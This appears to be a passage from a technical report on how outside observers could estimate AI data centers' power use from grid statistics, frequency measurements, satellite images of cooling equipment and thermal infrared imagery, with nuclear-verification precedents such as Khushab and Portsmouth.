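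The residual's shape helps identify its cause. Air conditioning raises the load on hot afternoons, and electric cars often charge in the evening, while a data center draws about as much power at 3 a.m. in April as at 5 p.m. in July, apart from some extra cooling. But a chemical plant or smelter can have the same flat profile. Data centers also tend to fill with servers over months, so the residual may rise gradually rather than all at once.

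The size of the region also matters. If the standard deviation of the errors stays at 2% of load, it would be about 2,000 MW across PJM but only 60 MW in a region that uses 3 GW. The residual method therefore works best in small areas with large data centers. Like every method that relies on grid data, it misses load that runs on a site's own generators.

### False and missing statistics

All of this assumes that nobody has falsified the figures. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have tested official statistics with energy data before, using gaps between China's reported economic growth and its energy consumption to suggest that the growth figures were too high. According to a leaked American cable, Li Keqiang, then the party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the US ambassador in 2007 that he followed electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending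 because the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) were "man-made".

Such tests have a mixed record. In 2001 the economist Thomas Rawski pointed out that China had reported economic growth of about 25% between 1997 and 2000 but a fall in energy use of about 13%. He concluded that officials had exaggerated the growth. However, part of the mismatch arose because the energy figures were too low. Small coal mines that had officially closed kept producing, and China's statisticians later raised their estimates of coal use. Electricity generation had risen by about a fifth over the same years. In 2015 the statisticians again raised their past figures for coal use, by as much as 17% for some years.

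Electricity statistics are harder to falsify than coal statistics because power plants, grid companies and customers each meter the same electricity, and most of them pay or receive money for it. An official who underreports consumption has to explain where the rest of the electricity went. This is also a reason to trust electricity data more than GDP, and researchers have compared the two to look for political manipulation. In a 2016 study of Chinese provinces, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace found that GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by a wider margin in years when a province's top leaders changed, which is when officials had the most to gain from good results.

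Even so, a gap between the two is not proof of fraud, because an economy that shifts from steel to software can grow quickly without using much more power. Economists who run these tests also treat the electricity figures as reliable, which is reasonable when officials earn promotions for economic growth. But a power cap would give a government a reason to understate its electricity use.

A government could also hide a data center without falsifying the total, by reporting its consumption under another industry. An aluminum smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year uses around 770 MW. If the smelter closed and a data center took over its connection, the regional load would stay almost the same, and a residual method that subtracted the smelter as known industry would miss the data center. To catch this, an observer would have to check whether the smelter still operates, perhaps with satellite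 images or shipping records.

It is even simpler for a government to withhold data by publishing less detail, delaying the figures or classifying them. Observers would notice if publication suddenly stopped and would have a reason to look more closely, but they could not estimate power use from the stop alone.

### Measuring power swings on the grid

Even if a government withholds statistics, anyone with a suitable sensor and an electrical outlet can measure the grid's voltage and frequency, both of which AI training can affect. During each training step, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models the resulting power draw as a square wave. If a step takes 1 to 10 seconds, the draw swings at 0.1 to 1 hertz (Hz).

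The swings change the voltage mostly near the site, because the voltage drop along the lines and transformers grows with the current. The effect on frequency spreads across the *interconnection*, the whole network of generators that turn in step. When load rises, the generators slow slightly until their controls respond. At first the frequency changes at a rate of

> f × ΔP ÷ (2E),

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the change in load and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Assume that E is 1,000 gigawatt-seconds on a 60 Hz grid. A data center that swings 50 MW above and below its average every 2.5 seconds moves the frequency at 0.0015 Hz per second in each direction. It has 1.25 seconds before the direction reverses, so the total movement is about 0.002 Hz.

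That is tiny, but a regular swing can stand out from random noise in a long recording. It can also grow, because groups of generators far apart naturally swing against each other at about 0.1 to 0.7 Hz, and training can push them at the same frequency. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about these oscillations in May 2026. The alert listed AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to introduce them.

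Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data-center region, has published some of the best field measurements. Its sensors record voltage and current about 30 times a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Dominion's data from more than a year at a 100 MW AI training site revealed a regular swing at about 0.40 Hz, which analysts had first mistaken for a stability problem. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) show that the pattern at this site can change completely every few days, and they attribute such changes to new training configurations and schedules.

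An outside observer therefore can't rely on a fixed signature, and other equipment also produces swings. Mishra and colleagues describe a second data center, not used for AI training, where a faulty backup power supply caused oscillations above 14 Hz for more than two hours. Sensor data from that site also showed a disturbance from a nearby arc furnace.

Dominion could link its measurements to particular sites because it had sensors on the right parts of its own grid. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes a way to detect when the power use of several data centers swings at the same time, but the method uses the utility's readings from the substations that supply them. Anyone with those readings can already see how much power each substation delivers.

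From farther away, it is difficult to locate a swing in power use and harder to estimate its size. A swing of the same size can have a large effect at one point on the grid and a small one at another, depending on how the generators move, so an observer would need a good model of the grid as well as the location. Even a perfect measurement of the swing would not give the site's average draw, because a 100 MW site and a 1,000 MW site that both swing by 40 MW can produce the same signal.

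Sudden disconnections are easier to measure. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused data centers to switch to backup generators. PJM (2026) put the lost load at about 3,800 MW and reported that the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Utility Dive reports that PJM's load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW. The region's data centers must have been drawing at least that much before the fault, and possibly more, because some may have stayed connected.

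Even here, the grid operators' figures don't match exactly. According to PJM, a Dominion official described two waves of 2,970 MW and 1,099 MW, which add up to 4,069 MW, 7% more than the total.

An outsider could have made only a rough estimate of the size of the event from the frequency alone. If the grid was at exactly 60 Hz before the fault, each thousandth of a hertz corresponded to about 41 MW. But the frequency often varies by 0.01 or 0.02 Hz on an ordinary day, which is equivalent to 400 to 800 MW at that rate. The conversion rate also depends on which generators are running. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) uses a network of sensors across North America to measure the frequency during disturbances, but takes the size of each event in megawatts from NERC's records.

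Several sensors can help locate a sudden event, because the disturbance reaches the nearest ones first. This works best for a single large loss of load or generation and is much less useful for a site of a few hundred megawatts that never disconnects. The sensors also have to be on the same interconnection. A foreign government could perhaps run one sensor in its embassy, but it would need others elsewhere in the country to locate an event.

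New grid rules may also weaken the signal from training. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a large utility in the southeastern United States, limits a data center's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and to 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. Operators can meet such limits with batteries or by changing how the chips run. A site could then draw hundreds of megawatts while the swings that reach the grid stay below 10 MW.

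## Estimating power from cooling equipment

A data center's cooling system has to remove the heat from nearly all the power its servers use, including power generated on site, which grid data miss. The largest parts of the system usually stand outdoors because they need a constant flow of fresh air, and Epoch AI uses satellite images of them to estimate a data center's power. The current edition of its database, *Data Centers*, covers 96 sites with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 GW and a facility power capacity of 19.6 GW. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it said it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That is roughly true when the observer has identified the equipment correctly, but with a wrong identification the estimate can be off by a factor of several.

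### Recognizing the equipment

An air-cooled chiller is a long box with rows of small fans on top. A refrigerant inside it absorbs heat from the data center's cooling water, and the fans blow outdoor air over coils to remove that heat. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each. A cooling tower has fewer, much larger fans, often several meters across. It sprays warm water over a porous material while the fans pull air through, and some of the water evaporates, which removes heat.

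Some air-cooled condensers have fans as large as a cooling tower's and can look much like one from above. However, they evaporate no water and remove far less heat per fan.

Epoch AI prefers images with pixels of 30 cm or less, which show how many fans each unit has. Even at that resolution, some equipment is hard to recognize. In *forced-draft* towers, the fan sits at the side or the bottom, so an observer has to look for a metal grid on top and the pipes around it. These towers have up to 40% of the market, according to Barth, Menberg and colleagues in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (2025).

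Water-cooled chillers pass their heat to cooling towers, which release it to the air, so an observer who adds the capacities of both will count the same heat twice. These chillers are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the error can occur when some are visible next to the towers. At Colossus 1, which has cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, adding the two is correct because each releases its own heat to the air.

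Software can help find cooling equipment in aerial images. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023) tested an image-recognition model on the German city of Freiburg. In one industrial area, the model detected 88% of an estimated 205 MW of cooling capacity, and 88% of its detections were correct. In the city center, it detected a similar share of the capacity, but nearly a quarter of its detections were false.

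### From fans to megawatts

The heat a unit can remove depends on how much air its fans move and how much heat each cubic meter of air carries away. Fans of one type tend to be similar in size and speed, so the number of fans is a good guide to an air-cooled chiller's capacity. For cooling towers, fan size matters more. If capacity grows with a fan's area, and so with the square of its diameter, misjudging the diameter of a 5.5 m fan by one 30 cm pixel (about 5%) throws off the capacity estimate by about 11%.

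Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them, which are formulas that predict capacity from visible features. The features include the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the whole unit, and cooling towers have a separate formula from air-cooled chillers. Once the observer has a capacity for each unit, the rest is arithmetic:

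> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

> facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* allows for heat from sources other than servers and network equipment, such as power supplies and lights inside the building. The cooling has to remove this heat too, so its capacity normally lies between IT power and facility power.

Suppose an image shows 65 air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, and the regression gives 70 kW of cooling per fan. Each chiller can remove 1.68 MW of heat, and all 65 can remove about 109 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 99 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a facility power of 139 MW.

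That last step depends on who owns the building. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for a different value. It bases these defaults partly on reported averages. The Uptime Institute's industry survey found an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, while Google averaged 1.09 across its own sites in 2025. If a hyperscaler owned the 65 chillers, the estimate from the same image would be 119 MW instead of 139 MW.

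The type of cooling also affects peak PUE, because cooling with dry air generally takes more electricity than evaporating water. A hyperscaler that uses only air-cooled chillers may therefore have a higher peak PUE than the default.

### Google Omaha

In Epoch AI's clearest demonstration, an image of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. The model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these features, or about 15 MW per fan.

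A permit document provides a check, because it states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Engineers commonly assume 3 gallons per minute for each *cooling tower ton*, a unit of heat removal equal to 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion is

> 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

> 48,160 tons × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The estimate from the image is within 0.6% of this. For a figure that began with a count of fans, that is remarkably close.

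However, the permit gives a flow of water, and the heat removed also depends on how much the water cools:

> heat = flow × heat capacity of water × temperature drop.

The rule of 3 gallons per minute corresponds to a 10 °F (5.6 °C) drop in water temperature. If the water at Omaha cooled by only 5 °F, the same flow would remove 106 MW of heat. The permit therefore confirms that the model can predict a tower's nominal size, but it doesn't show that the towers ever remove 210 MW.

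The tower ton also assumes that the tower serves a chiller. It is 25% larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration, which is 12,000 BTU per hour, because the tower has to remove heat from the chiller's compressor as well as from the building. If Omaha's towers serve chillers, only about 168 MW of the 210.5 MW is available for heat from inside the building. If the water bypasses the chillers in cool weather, or the site has no chillers, nearly all of the 210.5 MW is available.

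The larger discrepancy is between the building's cooling capacity and its listed power. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, Epoch AI's formula would give 191 MW of IT power for 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 230 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* now lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building, or 237 MW for all three. At the same peak PUE, each building's facility power would be 95 MW, less than half of this building's cooling capacity.

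*Google Omaha* gives no reason for the difference. A smaller temperature drop could account for much of it, since 106 MW would be only slightly more than the building needs. Google may also have installed spare towers or left room for chips that use more power. Even a near-perfect estimate of cooling capacity was not enough to determine the building's IT power.

### How large the error is

Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity in two cases, and reports that the model's predictions matched it almost perfectly in both. In cases with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference. Errors could be larger, because the same unit can remove more or less heat depending on the temperatures and fan speeds at which it runs. Based on manufacturers' specifications, actual capacity could be as much as twice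 the prediction or as little as half.

The reference values have errors of their own. To estimate IT power from chips, Epoch AI uses

> IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14,

where the factor of 1.14 covers network equipment and other hardware outside the AI servers. For 100,000 H100s at 1.28 kW each, this gives 146 MW. Epoch AI considers this more trustworthy than the cooling model, but it depends on a chip count that often comes from the company.

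Epoch AI also tuned the cooling model on the reference data, so the comparison is not an independent test. The largest error was higher before tuning, and the range of 77% to 118% describes the tuned model. Even a poor model can fit a small set of sites well if its designers adjust it to them, and its errors at a new site may be larger.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the actual IT power would be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one estimate in 20 would be off by more than a factor of 1.67. An inspector checking a site against a power cap would have to allow for errors of this size.

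Barth and colleagues offer a more independent test of the general approach. They built their own regressions, using the number of fans for air-cooled chillers and the floor area of each unit for cooling towers, and then compared the results with equipment whose capacity they knew:

| Equipment | Number of units | Known capacity | Error in the total | Average deviation per unit, weighted by capacity |
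|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers at a German research campus | 36 | 14.9 MW | 7.7% too high | 18.5% |
| Cooling towers in Manhattan | 596 | 2.3 GW | 23% too high | 48% |

Estimates for chillers above 400 kW were never off by more than 25%. Cooling towers were much harder to estimate, and Barth and colleagues' method generally overestimated those with capacities above 16 MW. Data centers tend to have large towers, and the seven at Omaha average 30 MW each. Epoch AI's model uses different features, so it may not share this bias, but the overestimates are a reason to doubt that two good matches are enough to show that it is accurate.

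Barth and colleagues then used the measured errors to correct their formulas and estimated the uncertainty of the results at different scales. The standard deviation was 51% of the cooling capacity for a single building in Manhattan, 33% for a city block, about 4 to 5% for a district, and less than 2% for all of Manhattan. As with the residual method, errors that the units share, such as a model overestimating every tower of a popular design, do not average out.

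Comparing several kinds of evidence is therefore more useful than repeating one. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building at Abilene, including company statements, the cooling model and the chip model. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

### The mistake at Fairwater

Epoch AI's largest published error was its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch mistook the large fans for cooling towers, applied the tower formula and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

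The mistake is understandable. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a closed loop of cooling water with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across. These fans are even larger than Omaha's, but they blow air over metal fins without evaporating water.

By a rough calculation, a cooling tower can remove about five times as much heat as dry fins with the same airflow and temperature rise, though the fans may look the same from above. Air that warms by 10 °C as it passes over dry fins carries away about 12 kilojoules of heat per cubic meter. Air that enters a cooling tower saturated with moisture at 25 °C and leaves saturated at 35 °C carries away about 60 kilojoules per cubic meter, because it also takes up water vapor.

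Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the site. All of it belongs to the first building, since the second was still an unfinished shell in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*. At a peak PUE of 1.2, facility power is about 440 MW. The original estimate of 1.5 GW was between three and four times too high, far outside the model's normal range of error. Epoch AI's current figure draws on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data. The cooling model is among the listed sources for Omaha but not for Fairwater.

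One of at least two ways to catch such a mistake is to compare the power with the floor area. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings with a combined 1.2 million square feet, or about 111,000 m². Even spread across all three, 1.5 GW would be more than 13 kW per square meter. By comparison, the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, which its developer announced as an AI facility, is planned to have 100 MW on 100,000 m², or 1 kW per square meter.

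The other way is to check the water supply. Barth and colleagues assume that a cooling tower must replace about 2% of the water flowing through it. By the same conversion as at Omaha, 1.5 GW of cooling towers would need roughly 110,000 m³ of fresh water a day, as much as a city of several hundred thousand people uses. Microsoft's closed loop needs to be filled only once. Water permits or utility records could have shown that Fairwater's supply was far too small for such towers.

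### Buildings with little or no visible cooling

Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI excludes these buildings from its cooling model, though it expects the design to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space. Amazon's designs matter for outside estimates because the company owns the largest site in the database by IT power, a 1,037 MW site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

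One alternative is to estimate power from floor area. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) trains a machine-learning model on sites with known capacities, then uses features such as square footage and climate to fill in missing values. This is reasonable for a large group of similar buildings but risky for a single AI data center, because power per square meter varies so much. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a 10 MW facility could fit into about 2,000 m², or 5 kW per square meter, five times the figure for Ajman.

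Backup generators can also help in estimating a site's power use. Air-quality permits in the United States often list their number and capacity, and many owners install enough to run the whole site. But according to Epoch AI, some of the largest AI data centers have backup capacity well below their power use, so an estimate based on generators may be too low.

Small data centers are hard to identify even when their cooling equipment is visible. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers are generally economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of them next to a 2,000 m² building would be suspicious, because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But a 1 MW data center would probably use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a 100 kW one could fit inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning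 units.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW limit with an experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to classify buildings in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They acknowledge that this is a single piece of open research and that an intelligence agency might do better.

An owner could try to hide a larger site from a fan count by cooling it without outdoor fans, for example with river water. A flow of about 2.4 m³ per second, warmed by 10 °C, would carry away 100 MW of heat. This would require large pipes and a suitable location, and the warm water could show up in infrared images.

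### Capacity and the 2024 objections

Even a perfect count of cooling equipment shows only how much heat the site could remove. Epoch AI says that average consumption at the sites it studies is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If it estimates a facility's capacity at 140 MW and the true figure is within a factor of 1.4, the capacity is between 100 and 196 MW, and the average draw could be from 60 to 157 MW.

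Data centers are still better suited to this method than most buildings. Barth and colleagues use estimates that the cooling system in a New York office removes as much heat in a year as it would in 540 to 1,160 hours at full capacity, or 6 to 13% of the year. An observer who knew an office's cooling capacity but not how people used the office would have little idea of its average load.

A new data center's capacity is almost useless for estimating its power draw until the building fills with servers. At Omaha, Epoch AI saw three cooling towers installed at the second building in July 2024 and estimated that the building began operating that November. It based the date partly on how long the roof had been complete and how finished the outdoor equipment looked, neither of which shows how many servers were running.

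Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing and its governance, raised broader doubts in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from them.

The Federation concedes that images can't show the chips or other indoor hardware. But it says images can independently confirm which equipment stands outside and how far construction has progressed, and can support broad estimates of capacity. At Ajman, for example, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, while images taken that month showed that parts of the foundation were still missing.

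The two sides disagree less about power consumption than they first appear to. The Federation points out that nobody can determine fan speed from the images, and it treats Epoch AI's results as estimates of capacity rather than measurements of consumption. Heim and Pilz are therefore right that images are a poor way to measure consumption. Their doubt is less convincing for capacity, which an observer can often estimate to within tens of percent.

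Still, the Federation's own example is a weak test of the cooling model. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and calls this consistent with the published expectation of 300 MW, but a range that wide would also be consistent with 450 MW. The Federation's favorable view of the model is also not fully independent, because the report's author helped analyze and label images for Epoch AI's database.

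The objection about chips matters for an agreement that limits computing capacity, but it would not matter for a power cap. Epoch AI often has to infer a site's chip type from the owner's known purchases and the building's opening date. An error there changes the estimate of computing capacity even if the megawatts are correct.

### The Khushab reactors

Nuclear analysts have used cooling equipment in a similar way for decades. Pakistan's reactors at Khushab produce plutonium for weapons and, as far as outsiders can tell, no electricity. Their heat has to leave through the cooling system, and the amount of heat indicates how much plutonium they can make. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000) estimated from the size of the first reactor's cooling towers that they could remove 50 to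 100 MW of heat. The institute believed the reactor's own capacity was about 50 MW.

In July 2006 the same institute reported that Pakistan was building a second reactor at Khushab that could produce more than 1,000 MW of heat. The US government disagreed, and a State Department spokesman said the reactor would be "over 10 times less capable". Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also thought the estimate was far too high, and put the capacity at 40 to 100 MW in *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (2006).

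The gap came from how the institute interpreted an image of the unfinished reactor building, not from a disagreement about cooling towers, which Pakistan had not yet built for the new reactor. The image showed a dark ring about 5 m across, which the institute took for the reactor vessel, the container that holds the fuel. The vessels of four large American plutonium reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, were 5 to 5.6 m across, so the institute concluded that the new reactor would have comparable power.

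Cochran accepted the measurement but thought the ring was a radiation shield that would surround a smaller vessel. He compared it with CIRUS, a 40 MW reactor in India whose vessel is about 2.8 m across but whose surrounding iron shields have an outer diameter of about 5.4 m. The ring at Khushab also looked dark and thick, like cast iron, while reactor vessels of this kind have thinner walls of aluminum or stainless steel.

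The institute replied that CIRUS was an old design that Pakistan was unlikely to copy. It had also consulted an expert who said that builders install the vessel before the shielding. Cochran answered that he used the old reactors only to show what such a ring could be. At CIRUS, the heavy floor plate under the vessel had to be in place first. All the heavy-water reactors he reviewed, including one type with a capacity of more than 2,000 MW, had factory-made vessels.

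Vessel size was also a weak guide to power. India's Dhruva reactor produces 100 MW of heat from a vessel about 3.7 m across. A Savannah River reactor with a 5 m vessel typically ran at 2,150 MW, more than 20 times as much heat from a vessel about a third wider. Both sides agreed that building size was no better a guide.

Cochran proposed waiting for the cooling system. The first reactor had a row of eight cooling cells, about 58 m long and 10 m wide. A Soviet engineering estimate from the late 1950s gave 0.093 to 0.116 MW of heat for each square meter of such a tower. For 580 m², that comes to

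> 580 × 0.093 = 54 MW

> 580 × 0.116 = 67 MW.

Cochran considered this consistent with a reactor of about 40 MW, especially because cooling towers work less well in Khushab's hot climate. At the same rate, a 1,000 MW reactor would need 8,600 to 10,800 m² of towers, or 15 to 19 times the area at the first reactor. Pakistan could have chosen a different cooling technology, but equipment for that much heat would have been easy to see. Cochran said that another row of 8 to 16 cells, each about 70 m², would be strong evidence for a capacity of 50 to 100 MW.

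By 2012 Pakistan had completed three reactors at the site, and analysts could measure their cooling towers. Patton (2012), in *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis*, used three-dimensional analysis of satellite images to test whether the towers' horizontal area was a sound basis for an estimate. Patton estimated 40 to 90 MW of heat for each reactor, which is close to Cochran's range and less than a tenth of the institute's figure for the second reactor. Patton used the area to set an upper bound on plutonium production, since a reactor can run below the capacity of its cooling towers but can't exceed it for long.

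## What thermal infrared images show about a running site

Counting a site's chillers shows how much heat they could remove, but not whether they are running. Thermal infrared images can help, because running equipment is usually warmer than idle equipment. But only a small part of a data center's heat reaches the sensor as radiation, so the images are much better at showing that a site is running than how many megawatts it draws.

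### What the sensor records

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and it emits more as it gets warmer:

> emitted power per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The *emissivity* ε is the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. It is around 0.9 for gravel or concrete and can be below 0.1 for shiny metal. A thermal sensor records the radiation, so the observer has to assume an emissivity to calculate the temperature.

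In *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, Bernstein (2001) estimated that a 5% change in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature of a large industrial roof by 2 to 3 °C. Bernstein also estimated that sunshine can warm the roof by 10 to 15 °C and that a steady wind of 6.7 m per second can cool it by about 15 °C. Water vapor in the atmosphere absorbs some of the radiation and emits some of its own, while clouds block the view entirely. Comparing a building with its surroundings in the same image can cancel part of these errors, and night images largely avoid the effect of the sun.

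Even perfect surface temperature readings would miss most of a data center's heat. Suppose a 100 MW data center has 20,000 m² of roofs and equipment, all 10 °C warmer than they would be if the site were idle. At an emissivity of 0.9 and temperatures near 30 °C, each square meter emits about 58 watts more, or 1.2 MW in total. The other 99% of the heat leaves mainly in moving air and water vapor. Thermal sensors barely detect the warm air because they work at wavelengths that clear air hardly absorbs or emits, which is what allows them to image the ground.

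The heat that leaves a cooling tower is

> heat = ρ × w × A × [c × (T_out − T_in) + L × (q_out − q_in)],

where ρ is the density of air, w its speed, A the area of the opening, c the heat capacity of air, T its temperature, L the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, and q the share of water vapor in the air. Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, use this equation for a power plant's tower with 12 fans, each in an opening 10 m across with air leaving at about 6 m per second. If the air enters at 20 °C and 50% humidity and leaves saturated at 35 °C, each cubic meter carries away about 17 kilojoules as warmth and 76 as vapor. That comes to 44 MW per fan and about 530 MW for the whole tower. More than four-fifths of it is in the vapor, which an observer can't calculate from the temperature of a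 roof.

### Pixel size and timing

| Satellite or sensor | Width of a thermal pixel | How often it can image a site |
|---|---|---|
| MODIS, on two NASA satellites | About 1 km | At least daily |
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | Every 16 days |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | Every 16 days |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Every 8 days between them |
| Multispectral Thermal Imager (US Department of Energy) | 20 m | 10 to 33 clear images of each test site in about two years |
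| SatVu (commercial) | 3.5 m | Up to 20 times a day from a future constellation, according to the company |

Clouds reduce these numbers. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat 5 images of one Ohio site taken over ten years, but only 50 were usable, or five a year.

Bernstein suggests that a plant should cover about ten pixels for an observer to detect that it is operating. Landsat 8 and 9 have 100 m thermal pixels, so the plant would have to cover 100,000 m², as much as the planned floor area of the Ajman data center. Individual chillers are far too small for Landsat to detect. A 30 m² chiller that is 20 °C warmer than its surroundings raises the average temperature of a pixel by only 0.06 °C, while Landsat's thermal resolution is around 0.5 to 1 °C at best. With 3.5 m pixels, the same chiller covers two or three pixels, and an observer could compare it with the one next to it.

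### Telling whether a site is running

The best precedent for detecting a running data center is detecting a running gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium in very large buildings and uses enormous amounts of electricity. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, concluded that commercial satellites could show whether such plants and dedicated plutonium reactors were operating. They also considered ordinary images, in which a vapor plume over a large cooling tower shows that the tower is in use.

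Bernstein then examined one plant, in Portsmouth, Ohio, in detail. In Landsat 5 images from February 1991 and March 1994, the roofs of its three main buildings were 11 to 22 °C warmer than the scene average. The sun caused some of this difference, and Bernstein had no image of the plant shut down for comparison. The conclusion that the images show the plant operating therefore rests partly on a calculation of heat flow through the roof. In that calculation, with 60 °C air under the ceiling and 4 °C air outside, the roof would be about 14 °C warmer than the outside air even without sun.

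A data center's roof is a much weaker clue, because its halls have to stay cool. If the air under the ceiling is 25 °C, Bernstein's equation gives a roof about 5 °C warmer than the outside air on the same 4 °C day, and a heated warehouse would look the same. The difference disappears on a 25 °C day. An observer therefore has to look mainly at the chillers, cooling towers and transformers, which requires much smaller pixels than Landsat's.

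In January 2026, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company claims that the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026). A bitcoin mine is a reasonable stand-in for an AI data center because both run dense computing equipment that needs constant cooling.

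The claim is plausible, but SatVu has published little that would let outsiders test it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) doesn't give the date of the image or the mine's power draw at the time, and it doesn't compare the apparently active sections with the owner's records. In the same piece, SatVu promises investors monitoring that works "regardless of weather", but its *Use case* on the Yongbyon nuclear site in North Korea says that haze made strong heat signals harder to distinguish in an image from November 17, 2023.

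Yongbyon is the better test because observers have other evidence of when its reactors run. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared 29 sets of Landsat 8 and 9 images from January 2022 to March 2024 with reports from UN experts and other sources. The site has an older reactor, known as the 5 MWe reactor for its electrical output, and a newer light-water reactor. The older reactor produces roughly 25 MW of heat at full power, as much as a medium-sized data center.

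The reactors or the river beside them showed strong heat in eight of the months. In seven other months when at least one reactor was running, the signal was weak, and in February 2023 it was absent. An observer who counted only strong signals would have missed a running reactor about half the time.

CSIS found no strong signal when the reactors were known to be off, and concludes that a strong signal probably means they are running. That conclusion is reasonable, but the report describes only three images taken during interruptions in operation. A method that gave a false alarm in half of such images would still give none in three images one time in eight.

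SatVu's finer images don't fully agree with these results. CSIS lists a strong signal for October 2023 and a weak one for November, while SatVu reports limited heat on October 28 and clear signs of operation on November 23. The images may come from different days, so both could be right. If so, one image a month isn't enough to track a site that starts and stops.

### Comparing activity over time

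Portsmouth also shows why it is hard to tell from two images whether a site has become busier. Between 1991 and 1994 the plant stopped producing highly enriched uranium and shut down 85 to 90% of the equipment in one of its three main buildings. Yet that building's roof went from 11.1 °C above the scene average in 1991 to 17.7 °C above it in 1994, mainly because the day in 1991 was colder and much windier.

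Comparing neighboring buildings in the same image works better. The building that later shut down was only 0.6 °C cooler than the busiest one in 1991, but 4.0 °C cooler in 1994. This fits the shutdown, but Bernstein did not consider it conclusive. The supplier's image processing could account for about 2 °C, and a small change in one roof's emissivity for the rest. Even if the whole difference was real, shutting down nearly nine-tenths of the equipment cooled the roof by only a few degrees relative to its neighbor.

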